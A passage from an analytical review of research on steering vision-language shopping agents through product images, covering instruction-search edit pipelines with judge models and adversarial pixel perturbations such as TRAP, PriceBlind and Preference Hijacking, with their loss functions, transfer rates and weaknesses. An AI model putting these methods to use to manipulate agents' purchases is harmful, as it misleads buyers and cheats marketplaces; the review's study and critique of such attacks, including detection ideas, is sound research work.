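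None of these three experiments changes only the light, crop and background of one listing's photograph and then has an agent choose between listings. But Cherep and colleagues had a VLM describe the visible differences between each original image and its optimised version. Researchers could partly fill the gap by using those descriptions to separate the houses that gained a pool or new siding from those that gained only a better sky, then comparing how often each group was chosen.

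## Finding effective edits through written feedback

A seller could improve a backpack photograph by writing instructions for an image editor and keeping whichever result an agent prefers. Cherep and colleagues automated this process with a program that needs no human supervision. The program writes an instruction, has an editor carry it out, and shows the result to a judge model, the VLM whose choices and comments guide the search. It then uses the judge's comments to write a better instruction.

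### Searching over instructions

Classic attacks on image classifiers change pixel values directly. A photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels contains more than three million numbers, and most ways of changing them produce noise. Cherep and colleagues instead vary an instruction of a few sentences and leave the pixels to the editing model, Nano Banana. If *x*₀ is the original photograph and *p* the instruction, the editor returns

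*x*(*p*) = Edit(*x*₀, *p*)

and the program looks for the *p* whose image has the highest utility to the judge, provided that the subject stays the same.

Editing models are trained to produce plausible photographs, so nearly any instruction gives a natural-looking picture, and a person can read the most effective instruction afterwards. But the search can only find edits that a language model can describe and the editing model can carry out, which excludes pixel-level perturbations because they can't be described in words.

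Each instruction has a fixed part and a variable part. For hotels, the fixed part is a request to make the space more appealing to travellers and leave its structure unchanged. The zero-shot edit uses only the fixed part and takes one call to the editor and no judge. The three search methods rewrite only the variable part, so the editor always receives the request to preserve the structure.

### What a comment adds to a choice

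The researchers can't compute a gradient through a commercial judge model, but they can have it choose between two images, which gives them very little information. If the judge rejects a picture of a hotel lobby at dusk, the program receives only that result, and might next try brighter light, a new carpet or a pianist. A written comment that the lobby looks deserted narrows the options considerably.

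Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, compare written comments to a gradient because both suggest a direction for the next change. They argue that a search guided only by choices slows down sharply as the number of things it could change grows, and that directional comments avoid this slowdown under idealised assumptions. They don't claim that a comment is a true gradient. Comments are approximate and sometimes contradict each other, and the search isn't guaranteed to converge.

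The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment in designing molecules. A language model wrote each molecule as text, and software scored it for estimated binding to a protein and resemblance to a drug. Averaged over six proteins, the search reached a score of 9.91 with full comments and 8.17 when the feedback was only whether each molecule beat the last. Shuffling the comments between molecules lowered the score to 7.81, below the 8.13 from sampling many molecules without feedback, so the benefit came from what the comments said.

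Comments on a photograph of a hotel lobby are weaker information than comments in the molecule test, which included measurements from chemistry software. A judge's comment on a photograph is a model's account of its own preference. Even if the comment is that the light should be warmer, the model may have rejected the picture for some other reason.

A second experiment by Lee and colleagues is closer to the hotel case. GPT-5-mini compared drawings that a language model had produced as code, in five styles such as ink wash and stained glass. After five rounds of comments, the revised drawings matched or beat directly prompted drawings in all 20 combinations of subject and style, even when the direct prompt included the judge's criteria. Comments on pictures can evidently be useful without being accurate explanations, as long as each revised picture must win a comparison. VisualFeedbackDescent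 and Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization both require this, but VisualTextGrad does not.

### VisualTextGrad

VisualTextGrad (VTG) adapts *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature* as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (2025). TextGrad treats an AI system as a chain of steps. A language model criticises the system's output. In a second call, a model suggests how an earlier part of the chain, such as the prompt, should change to address the criticism, and in a third, a model rewrites the prompt. In one example, this raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 77.8% to 91.9%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues metaphorically call the criticism a textual gradient. Users can add constraints in ordinary language, but the researchers note that models follow these less reliably when there are many.

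Each round of VTG has four steps:

1. The editor applies the current instruction to the latest image, with the original photograph as a reference. In the first round, the variable part is empty, so the result is a zero-shot edit.
2. A language model acting as critic evaluates the instruction.
3. The program turns the criticism into advice on how to change the instruction.
4. A language model rewrites the instruction using the advice from recent rounds, under the constraint that the subject must not change.

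According to the published algorithm, the critic receives the instruction and some context built from the full prompt and the item's category, but not the image. The critic's prompt tells it that the editor has already applied the instruction and to assess how effective it is, so the critic has to infer the result from the text. It can't detect whether the editor ignored half of the instruction or introduced a visual error, such as a guest with three arms.

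VTG also never compares two images. Each version replaces the previous one whether it is better or worse, and the process runs for all 30 rounds because it has no rule for stopping early.

### VisualFeedbackDescent

VisualFeedbackDescent (VFD) adapts the method of Lee and colleagues. It keeps the best image so far, called the incumbent. In each round, a proposer model writes a new instruction based on earlier comments, and the editor applies it to the incumbent to produce a candidate. The judge compares the two images in both orders. If it picks the same image both times, that image wins the round. Otherwise, the program repeats the comparison, up to three attempts in total.

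The judge also describes the strengths and weaknesses of the image it rejected and explains what would have led it to choose that image instead. If the candidate loses, the proposer gets this comment for its next attempt. If the candidate wins, it becomes the incumbent and the program deletes the comments collected so far. The search ends after a certain number of failures in a row, though Cherep and colleagues don't specify how many. Searches lasted 24.9 rounds on average, ranging from 10 to 30.

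Deleting the comments departs from the original method, which adds every comment to a growing history. Lee and colleagues credit that history for their method's advantage over TextGrad in long searches. For photographs, deleting them makes some sense, because a complaint about a bare floor is out of date once the winning version has a carpet. But the proposer may then repeat a mistake it made before the last success.

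### One round of Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization

The researchers developed Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO), which keeps two competing images and has a panel of three judges vote between them. The judges are all Gemini 3 Flash, with differently worded instructions. For hotels, one acts as a travel agent, another as an experienced travel advisor and the third as someone helping a traveller choose.

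Suppose a hotel owner starts with a photograph of a plain lobby, and the program produces two versions, A with amber lamps and B with daylight and potted palms. The judges answer as follows.

| Judge | Choice with A shown first | Choice with B shown first | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agent | A | A | A |
| Travel advisor | A | B | Dropped |
| Traveller's helper | A | A | A |

The advisor picked whichever image came first, so the program drops its vote, and A wins 2–0. The two remaining judges comment on B. One likes the palms but finds the lobby empty, and the other wants somewhere comfortable to sit.

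The proposer receives these comments along with B's instruction and a history of earlier rounds. It is prompted to write three new instructions that are very different from one another. One adds a receptionist greeting a guest, another adds velvet armchairs under the palms, and the last adds a piano.

The editor applies each of the three instructions to A separately, with the original photograph as a reference. Each challenger combines the winning picture with one revision of the losing instruction, so the second might show amber lamps, palms and armchairs. One weakness is that the judges were commenting on B. If they had complained that B looked cold, the proposer might have asked for warm light that A already has.

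The challengers then compete against A. If the image with the armchairs does best, it replaces B, and the panel votes between it and A in the next round. A stays until a challenger gets more votes than A. After the first images, a winning picture therefore accumulates only edits that won a vote, while VTG applies 30 edits to every picture, whether or not the edits are good.

### When CVPO stops

CVPO stops early when the judges are close to evenly split, on the reasoning that neither image is then clearly better. Let *s* be the winner's share of the valid votes. From the minimum round onwards, the program stops if *s* is within some threshold *ε* of one half:

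|*s* − 0.5| < *ε*

With only three judges, few splits are possible.

| Valid votes | Split | Winner's share *s* | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2–0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1–1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1–0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | None | Undefined | Undefined |

Cherep and colleagues don't give the value of *ε*. If it is one sixth or less, only a 1–1 split can end the search, which requires one judge to contradict itself while the other two disagree. If it is above one sixth and at most one half, a 2–1 split would also end the search. If all three judges contradict themselves, that is strong evidence that the images are about equally attractive, but the share is then zero divided by zero, which the published algorithm doesn't cover.

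A 1–1 split is also weak evidence of a tie. If every answer is an independent draw, a 1–1 split occurs in 19% of rounds when the two images are equally attractive, and still in 14% when one image wins 65% of showings. The search could therefore easily stop while one image is clearly ahead. Three versions of the same model probably agree more often than this calculation assumes, but a larger panel would still make the rule more reliable. In practice, CVPO ran for 17.4 rounds on average.

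### Which method's images win

Cherep and colleagues then had all nine models choose between the final images from the three methods. Each choice probability below is again an average over two opponents, so each row adds up to about 1.5.

| Evaluated model | VTG | VFD | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL 235B | 0.131 | 0.601 | **0.771** |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.138 | 0.586 | **0.766** |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.190 | 0.561 | **0.766** |
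| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.140 | 0.604 | **0.761** |
| GPT-4o | 0.179 | 0.566 | **0.749** |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.167 | 0.617 | **0.726** |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.210 | 0.628 | **0.672** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.310 | **0.603** | 0.594 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.284 | **0.676** | 0.537 |

CVPO scores higher than VFD on seven of the nine models, and Cherep and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant on all seven except GPT-5.2, where the gap is only 0.043. VFD has a significant lead on Claude Haiku 4.5 and a negligible one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. VTG scores lowest on every model. The simple averages across the nine models are 0.70 for CVPO, 0.60 for VFD and 0.19 for VTG.

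CVPO's figures depend heavily on easy wins over VTG. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and each pairing carries equal weight, the Qwen row implies that CVPO beat VTG about 90% of the time but VFD only about 64%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, VFD beat CVPO about 60% of the time. These are rough estimates because the researchers describe the head-to-head data as heavily imbalanced.

### Why VTG falls behind

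One plausible cause is that VTG's critic sees only text. An instruction to fill a lobby with orchids, gold lamps and well-dressed guests might read well but produce a cluttered picture, and the critic can't detect the clutter without seeing the picture. Still, VTG's images beat the originals on all nine models and usually improved somewhat on the zero-shot edits, so criticizing the text alone has some value.

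VTG's lack of a contest to reject bad edits may matter just as much. VFD discards a bad edit as soon as the judge rejects it, whereas VTG applies its next edit on top of the bad one. The molecule experiment supports this explanation. TextGrad averaged 7.89 there, far below the 9.91 of Lee and colleagues' method and slightly below sampling without feedback. The experiment involved no images, so a critic's inability to see them can't explain the result. Lee and colleagues attribute it to TextGrad working only from the latest molecule. But they were testing their own method against a rival, and the test ran for 1,000 steps, many more than VTG's 30.

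Cherep and colleagues' results show that VTG as built is weak, but not which part is responsible. VTG's critic does not see the image, and VTG does not reject edits that lose a comparison. Changing each of these separately would show how much it matters, but the paper reports neither experiment.

### Does CVPO win only by trying more images?

VTG produces one image per round, for a total of 30, and VFD averages about 25. CVPO starts with two images and adds three in nearly every round, for a total of about 50. Any advantage CVPO has over VFD might simply be due to making twice as many attempts.

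In a test with one challenger per round, CVPO took 17.9 rounds on average and about 20 images, fewer than VFD. It still beat VFD, though by a smaller margin, so the extra challengers account for only part of CVPO's lead.

Other differences between the methods could explain the rest. CVPO collects six judgements in every vote, even with one challenger, while VFD collects between two and six per round. CVPO's proposer is also told to make substantive changes that help a hotel stand out from similar ones, while VFD's is told to make improvements that preserve what already works. Bolder pictures may win more often against other hotels whichever algorithm selects them. Running VFD with CVPO's prompts would show how much the wording contributes. Without that test, the evidence that CVPO works as a whole is stronger than the evidence that it works because images compete.

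### Noise, drift and a single judge

Checking both orders protects VFD from a judge that always prefers the first image, since such a judge never gives a usable answer. It offers less protection against random answers. Suppose a candidate is no better than the incumbent, and the judge picks each with probability one half at every showing. It chooses the candidate in both orders 25% of the time, chooses the incumbent in both orders 25% of the time and otherwise tries again. Over three attempts, the candidate's chance of winning is

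0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5² × 0.25 ≈ 0.44

so a useless edit would replace the incumbent in 44% of rounds. Even a slightly worse candidate, one that wins 40% of showings, would succeed 27% of the time. Real judges are probably more consistent than this. But each accidental success adds an unnecessary edit and resets the count of failures, which prolongs the search.

Selection can also make changes to the subject more likely to survive. The judges are asked which hotel they would recommend, not whether it is still the same hotel. Suppose one challenger in twenty alters the building, perhaps by adding a fireplace, and the judges always prefer the altered version. A typical CVPO search produces about 49 challengers, so there is a 92% chance that at least one is altered, and the contest would keep it. Even an editor that nearly always follows its instructions could therefore produce many altered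 winners. The judge's prompt adds to the risk by inviting comments on a hotel's decor and amenities, which the proposer may then try to add.

The search could also overfit to one model's preferences. Gemini 3 Flash is the judge in all three methods, and CVPO's panel does little to reduce this risk because its three members are all that same model. The editor also comes from Google, so it may be biased towards the same kinds of picture as the judge. However, Qwen, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 Mini, which come from other companies, favour CVPO's images at least as strongly as Gemini 3 Flash does, so the search probably did not overfit badly to its judge.

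The results for the Claude models may reflect some overfitting to Gemini 3 Flash's judgements. Compared with the other models, they show the smallest preference for CVPO, whose search relies most on those judgements, and the least aversion to VTG, which doesn't use Gemini to compare pictures. If Claude Haiku 4.5's order bias on text extends to images, the researchers may also have had to discard many of its answers. In a later experiment, people showed no clear preference among the three methods, so CVPO may exploit preferences that many VLMs share but their users don't. Repeating the search with a Claude model as judge, or with a panel of models from different companies, would help distinguish these explanations.

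### The cost of searching

The whole study took more than 1.8 million requests to models, 2.75 billion tokens and 125,000 generated images. Cherep and colleagues list the amount of computing required as a limitation. Based on the average number of rounds, the three searches over 400 photographs produced roughly 42,000 of the images, about a third. The rest came from preparing the photographs and from other experiments.

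A seller would need far less, because they would be promoting one backpack and wouldn't need to test nine models. One CVPO search takes about 50 images and perhaps a few hundred requests to the judge. With a single challenger per round, it takes about 20 images. The zero-shot edit takes one image and has a substantial effect, so a seller would have to decide whether the additional gain from a search justified the extra images and requests.

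## Finding slight image changes with gradients and stand-in models

A seller who can compute a model's gradients can adjust the backpack photograph directly instead of searching through instructions. The gradient gives a direction in which to change each pixel value, so a program can adjust all of them at once and leave the photograph looking almost the same. Research teams have tried this on agents that shop or compare pictures, and some report success rates of 80% or even 100%. Those rates depend heavily on what each team counted as a success and how much access to the model it assumed.

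### A limit on every pixel value

The attacker starts by defining a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the attacker wants. It might fall, for example, as the model assigns more probability to the answer "the second backpack". If *x* is the original photograph, δ the perturbation and L the loss, the problem is to

minimise L(*x* + δ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

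where ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any one value.

At each step of gradient descent, the program computes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If a value has moved further than ε from the original, the program sets it back to the limit. It then computes the gradient again, because the gradient changes with the image. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only one such step to make a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, whereas later attacks take many.

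Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, each color value can change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A beige pixel on the backpack's strap with red, green and blue values of 200, 180 and 150 could become 208, 172 and 158. A pure white pixel in the backdrop has values of 255, which can only decrease, to 247 at the lowest. Moving the bag to a forest trail might change that pixel's values from 255 to 60, far more than ε allows.

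The limit applies to each value separately, so every value in the photograph can change at once. People may still notice a change that stays within the limit. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, use a limit of 8/255 and expect people to miss the change or, at most, to think the picture is low quality.

### Why a CLIP model can stand in for a hidden one

If the agent's parameters are hidden, an attacker can compute the gradient through CLIP instead, since anyone can download it. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which learned together to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. An attacker can therefore aim for a meaning expressed in words. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, use a loss that falls as the image's vector moves towards one phrase and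 away from another:

L = distance(image, wanted phrase) − distance(image, unwanted phrase)

This loss doesn't involve the agent, so it is useful only if the agent's own encoder responds to the perturbation much as CLIP does. Jiang and colleagues argue that it often will, because the encoders in VLMs have similar designs and learned from similar data. They compute each perturbation against many CLIP-type models at once.

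They tested the idea by trying to make VLMs mistake one everyday object for another, with ε = 8/255. An attempt counted as a success if the model described the wrong object or no longer described the right one. The success rate averaged 62.5% on GPT-4.1, 65.8% on GPT-4o, 70.0% on Qwen-2.5-VL and 30.0% on Pixtral Large. It varied by object. GPT-4.1 confused cats and dogs in 95% of cases, but bicycles and motorcycles in only 45%.

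Perturbations transfer better when the stand-in model is closely related to the target. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), perturbations computed on one model succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on upgraded or further-trained versions of it, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families.

### What TRAP counts as a success

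*TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) reports a 100% success rate on three open models: LLaVA-1.5 34B, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.1. The attacker can change one picture and see the competing ones, but has only black-box access to the agent.

TRAP does not limit how much each pixel can change. It converts the picture into a CLIP vector and uses gradients to move that vector towards a flattering phrase such as "premium quality". Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, then redraws the picture from the new vector. The agent then chooses between the redrawn picture and three unaltered ones. Kang and colleagues repeat this choice 100 times with the pictures in random order, and stop the search once the agent picks the redrawn picture often enough.

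"Often enough" means at chance level, which is 1/*n* for *n* pictures. A finished picture counts as a success if the agent chooses it more often than that. With four pictures, chance is 25%, so a picture chosen in 26 of its 100 trials is a success, even though the agent chose another picture in the other 74. The 100% figure means that every picture passed this test, not that the agent always chose the attacker's picture.

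The choice of starting pictures also matters. Kang and colleagues used a negative prompt to generate a "bad image" for each of 100 cases, instead of starting from ordinary photographs, and checked that the agent picked it less often than chance. TRAP then had to make an unattractive picture about as attractive as its rivals. A seller whose photograph is already as good as the competition might gain nothing from this kind of success.

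Some of the successes could also be due to luck. If every redrawn picture were exactly as attractive as its three rivals, the agent would still choose each one in more than 25 of 100 trials about 45% of the time. TRAP makes up to 20 attempts per case and stops at the first that reaches the threshold, so nearly every search would appear to succeed. Even if the agent's true rate of choosing each redrawn picture were only 20%, about 84% of searches would still appear to succeed. Fresh trials on the finished pictures would remove this advantage, but the paper doesn't describe any.

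Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, because other methods did much worse. SPSA, which estimates gradients by trying random changes, reached 36% at most, and redrawing the pictures without optimisation reached 24%. Kang and colleagues report that TRAP's success rate stays high when they raise the threshold, so some pictures must have won well over a quarter of their trials. They don't report the average choice probability of the finished pictures, which would show how far preferences moved.

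Seip and Hein reran TRAP in a mock web shop with five products, where random choice would select each product 20% of the time. They tested Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, each in three agent set-ups. The agent chose the TRAP version between 11.7% and 20.4% of the time, less often than it chose the unaltered picture in all nine comparisons. This suggests that TRAP offers little to a seller who starts with a normal product photograph, but it doesn't refute the original result, because Seip and Hein used different models and were promoting a rival attack.

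It is also unclear whether a redrawn backpack is still the same backpack. TRAP penalises changes to the picture's general appearance and to features unrelated to the flattering phrase, but the search can still make such changes if they bring the picture closer to the phrase. Kang and colleagues say that a mask directs the edits to relevant regions, but their method averages the mask into a single number before using it, which discards the regions' locations. They also do not report having people check that the subject stayed the same. TRAP is therefore closer to a presentation edit made with gradients than to a perturbation, and it raises the same doubts about added pockets and better materials.

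### Changing the picture and the description together

Jiang and colleagues apply their perturbations to shopping in an attack they call Cross-Modal Preference Steering. The attacker is an ordinary seller who can edit their own product's picture and description. They can see the customer's request and the agent's replies, but not the model's internals. GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrites the description using the agent's replies as feedback, while the perturbation pushes the picture towards a matching phrase.

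The agent sees a page of eight films or eight products that all suit the request, and picks one. The success rate is the share of 100 rounds in which it picks the attacker's item, which would be 12.5% by chance.

| Evaluated model | Films, text only | Films, text and picture | Products, text only | Products, text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
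| Qwen-2.5-VL 32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

Most of the effect comes from the text. Adding the perturbed picture raised the rate by 3.5 points on average and by 8 at most. Each rate was measured over 100 rounds, so the standard error of a difference can be as large as 7 points, and no single gain is convincing. But none of the eight differences is negative, so the picture probably helps a little. The largest gains were on Qwen-2.5-VL, and the researchers had used a model from that family, with access to its internals, to choose the target phrases.

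An older attack that adds superlatives to a description did almost as well on GPT-4.1, at 70% for products. Cross-Modal Preference Steering is much harder to spot, at least for a model. The researchers told GPT-4.1 that one of the eight items had been manipulated and asked which. It found the superlatives 98% of the time, the combined attack 26% and a perturbed picture alone 20%.

In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues perturbed only the picture, aiming for something customers often search for, such as a marble table. GPT-4.1 chose the item 18.8% of the time, up from 11.8%, and Qwen-2.5-VL chose it 25.3% of the time, up from 6.5%. The GPT-4.1 percentages match 32 and 20 choices out of 170, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. The increase for Qwen-2.5-VL is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

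### Changing a stated opinion

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, tried to change the preferences expressed in models' replies. Their method, Preference Hijacking, needs white-box access, but the attacker doesn't have to know what the user will ask. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the reply the attacker wants and less likely to give the opposite one. They tested three small open models and measured how often each picked the attacker's answer from two options.

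The test most similar to choosing between listings joins two scenes into one picture, such as a soldier and a family, and asks the model questions such as which scene it would want to be part of. The perturbation raised the share of answers favouring war from 27.3% to 67.3% on LLaVA-1.5, from 14.6% to 78.2% on Llama 3.2 and from 5.5% to 40.0% on Qwen2.5-VL. For comparison, when the model was openly instructed to favour war, the share was 38.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and 72.7% on Llama 3.2.

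A seller could not easily reproduce this, because the perturbation covers both scenes and a seller controls only one of the competing pictures. The results come from 55 questions about a single joined picture, so they don't show how often the attack would work on other pictures.

The changes were also larger, with ε = 16/255. In another test, Lan and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5 criticise a city scene, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how fully its replies did so. The average score was 1.06 for the clean picture, 2.22 with ε = 8/255 and 4.00 with ε = 16/255.

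Some patterns also work on pictures the search never used. One of these, a frame around the photograph, raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of choosing negative answers about landscapes from 28.3% to 53.3%. However, a thick patterned frame is easy to see, so it lacks the main advantage of a slight change.

### Overriding a price limit

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) chose a task with a correct answer. The agent has to buy the cheaper of two items, one priced at $50 or less and the other at $200 or more. The attack succeeds if the agent picks the expensive one, which would be a clear mistake and not just a changed preference.

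Their attack, PriceBlind, changes only the expensive item's picture, with ε = 8/255, and leaves the printed price alone. Its loss has two parts: one falls as the model becomes more likely to click on that item, and the other falls as the picture's vector approaches the average vector of 500 cheap products. On Mobile-Agent-v2, a phone agent built on the open model Qwen-VL, the attack succeeded in 82% of 200 scenarios with both parts and in no more than 45% with either part alone. The agent picked the expensive item in 4% of scenarios with the clean picture and in 7% with random noise of the same size. On a second agent, AppAgent, PriceBlind succeeded in 79%.

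Those are white-box results. Qian and Kang also tried the pictures on closed models, using either one or two open models as stand-ins.

| Version of the expensive item's picture | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Visible "Best Deal" label | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Perturbation from one stand-in | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Perturbation from two stand-ins | 41% | 39% | 35% |

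Image changes found with one stand-in model worked less well for the seller than writing "Best Deal" across the photograph. Changes found with two transferred substantially, though they were about half as effective as the white-box attack. Adding a third and fourth stand-in raised the rate on GPT-4o only to 45%.

The closed models had the artificially simple task of looking at one screenshot and returning the coordinates of a click. The attacker also knew the screen layout in advance, including where the item would appear. Sellers rarely know this, because a marketplace decides the order of its listings. In a small additional test, success also depended on the type of encoder, falling from 82% on a CLIP encoder to between 39% and 52% on three alternatives.

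One supplementary figure is a reason for caution about small differences in the paper. An agent that read only the page's code, and never saw the picture, still picked the expensive item 13% of the time. Altered pixels can't have caused that, so ordinary errors must account for it.

The customer's wording also seems to matter. In another supplementary test, PriceBlind succeeded 68% of the time when the customer asked for something strictly under $50 and 95% of the time when the customer asked for "the best deal". The comparison is imperfect because a $200 item always breaks the $50 limit but may still be a good deal.

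### Newer models

White-box attacks still work well on newer open models. Seip and Hein's own method targets the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word of an answer draws on each part of the screen. Their perturbation concentrates attention on the seller's picture, wherever it appears on the page. In their five-product shop, agents chose the seller's product 83.7% of the time on average, up from about 20%. The same pictures worked on fine-tuned versions of the models, so a company that builds an agent on an open model may be vulnerable even if it keeps its version private.

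There is less evidence on current closed models. The newest closed models tested with TRAP, Cross-Modal Preference Steering, Preference Hijacking and PriceBlind are GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, from 2025. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested three newer ones, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They trained a network, SPARK, to produce a perturbation almost immediately, which an existing attack can then refine. This raised the success rate of the strongest attack they tried by 4.4 percentage points on the three closed models, so the models are not immune.

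However, the models in this test only wrote captions and made no choices. The attack tries to make a model describe one picture as if it were another, and the researchers compare its captions for the two pictures. A model that misdescribes a backpack may well choose differently, but the test doesn't measure how often this happens.

SPARK also reduces the computation such attacks need. On six open models, its perturbations worked 54.9% of the time without any refinement, more often than those of an established method that needs about 100 times as much computation. Shahgir and colleagues present SPARK partly as a way to protect images from automated scraping, which would require perturbing very large numbers of them.

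### Whether people would notice

Kang and colleagues call their pictures "human-imperceptible", and Jiang and colleagues make a similar claim, but neither paper reports showing the pictures to people. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their detector, which is a poor substitute for human viewers because the perturbations are designed to mislead VLMs. Qian and Kang measured similarity with LPIPS and treated a score above 0.05 as too visible. LPIPS can rank pictures by how much they changed, but the threshold wasn't based on asking shoppers what they could see. Elsayed and colleagues did show perturbed pictures to people, but they were testing whether the pictures altered people's answers.

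Some perturbations are evidently visible to models. In *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026), commercial models captioned the altered photographs. One caption mentioned a "slightly textured, almost painterly quality", and another mentioned a swirling, dream-like filter. A shopper might not recognise such a texture as an attack but could easily find the picture odd.

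### Compared with visible edits

Perturbations can transfer between models, so the two methods differ less in the access they need than the terms white-box and black-box suggest. Computing power isn't a serious obstacle either, since PriceBlind takes about 45 seconds per picture on one data-centre processor. But the seller needs more technical skill to run the attack than to make a visible edit.

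Visible edits appear to transfer more reliably to closed models than slight perturbations do, though none of these studies tested both methods on the same agent and products. By Luce's rule, the rise from 11.8% to 18.8% that Jiang and colleagues found on GPT-4.1 is roughly equivalent to a 13-point gain, from 50% to 63%, in a choice between two items. The corresponding gain on Qwen-2.5-VL is 33 points. Cherep and colleagues found gains of roughly 20 to 40 points on models from several companies after one round of visible editing. Perturbations can sometimes transfer better than Jiang and colleagues' did, as PriceBlind's results show, but those results depend on knowing the screen layout.

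A perturbation is hard to see, but a marketplace that finds one in a product photograph has strong evidence of tampering, because a seller has little innocent reason to add a computed pattern. A plainly visible change, such as a sunset behind a backpack, does not prove tampering, since honest sellers use attractive backgrounds too.

The agent's description of the product could also reveal a perturbation. If the perturbation works by making a plain table look like marble to the model, the marketplace can ask the model what the table is made of and compare the answer with the listing. A visible edit would pass that check because it doesn't have to make the model misidentify the product.

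## Measuring how far agents' choices move, and which cues move them

Visible edits shifted the choices of all nine models that Cherep and colleagues tested. If presentation made no difference, every version of an image would win about half of its comparisons, but the originals won only 22% to 34%, depending on the model and the search method. Zero-shot edits raised an image's probability of being chosen by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and a search often added another 0.1 to 0.3.

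### How far each model moved

The results below are for CVPO, the search method whose images won most often in comparisons among the three methods. Of the nine models, Qwen-3-VL has the widest gap between original and optimised images, and GPT-5.2 has the narrowest. Each figure is an average over comparisons with the other two versions, which always showed a different item.

| Evaluated model | Original | Zero-shot | Optimised | Gap, original to optimised |
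|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL 235B | 0.224 | 0.571 | 0.734 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (also the judge model) | 0.265 | 0.532 | 0.723 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.304 | 0.536 | 0.677 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.326 | 0.568 | 0.673 | 0.35 |

The optimised images did better than these averages when compared only with originals. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the Qwen-3-VL row implies that an optimised image beat an original about 83% of the time, and the GPT-5.2 row about 73%, so even the least affected model chose the optimised backpack more than twice as often as an unedited rival. The effect would probably be smaller for an agent that sees a page only once, because the researchers discarded pairs on which a model contradicted itself.

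The first edit, made from one general instruction, produced about two thirds of the total gain. Averaged over the nine models, the original images scored 0.28, the zero-shot edits 0.55 and CVPO's optimised images 0.70. A seller can therefore get most of the benefit without running a search. The editing model evidently makes changes that VLMs favour without any feedback from them, and Cherep and colleagues suggest that it may implicitly infer which properties have this effect.

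The gap shrinks with each newer OpenAI model, from 0.47 for GPT-4o to 0.42 for GPT-5 Mini and 0.35 for GPT-5.2. This could mean newer models are harder to sway, but three models of different sizes are weak evidence for a trend. Differences in how many pairs the researchers discarded could also contribute to the decline.

### Transfer from one judge model

Gemini 3 Flash judged the images in the CVPO and VFD searches. If the optimised images only exploited that model's quirks, they should have worked much better on it than on the others. The gaps between original and optimised images don't rule this out on their own. They are wider for Qwen-3-VL and GPT-4o, but they include the effect of the zero-shot step, in which the judge played no part.

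CVPO's search alone added 0.19 to the choice probability on Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in the search, and an average of 0.14 on the other eight models, none of which had a larger increase than the judge. For VFD, the increases were 0.24 and 0.19. About three quarters of the gain transferred to models that had no role in the search. The rest may be specific to the judge, though Gemini 3 Flash may just respond more strongly to such edits. Gemini 3 Pro had the second-largest increase from both methods, as would be expected if some of the edits suited Google's models especially well.

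This is good transfer by the standards of adversarial images. The perturbations in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, for example, lost most of their effect on models from other families. A perturbation depends on how a particular encoder responds to small pixel changes. Any competent encoder can recognise the content of a visible edit, such as a forest trail or a business suit, so the edit transfers as long as the second model has a similar preference. The results suggest that the nine models share many preferences.

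### Two rankings that disagree

VFD's optimised images averaged 0.73 against originals and zero-shot edits, slightly more than CVPO's 0.70, but CVPO's images beat VFD's on seven of the nine models in direct comparisons. A single utility scale shouldn't produce this pattern, because the image with the higher utility should do better against any common alternative.

The opponents may have differed slightly if each method's run produced its own zero-shot images. The researchers may also have discarded different shares of pairs in the two experiments. Or the models' preferences may not fit on one scale. For example, a lobby full of palms, velvet and guests might win against another heavily edited lobby but do less well against a plainer one. It isn't clear from the paper which explanation is right, so the utilities are best read as a convenient summary of choices. A seller can't assume that the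 best image against edited rivals is also the best against unedited ones.

### How the cues got their names

Cherep and colleagues built an automatic pipeline to find out what the successful edits had in common. A VLM first compares each original image with its optimised version and lists the visible differences. For a backpack, the differences might be that a forest trail has replaced the white background and a hand now holds the strap.

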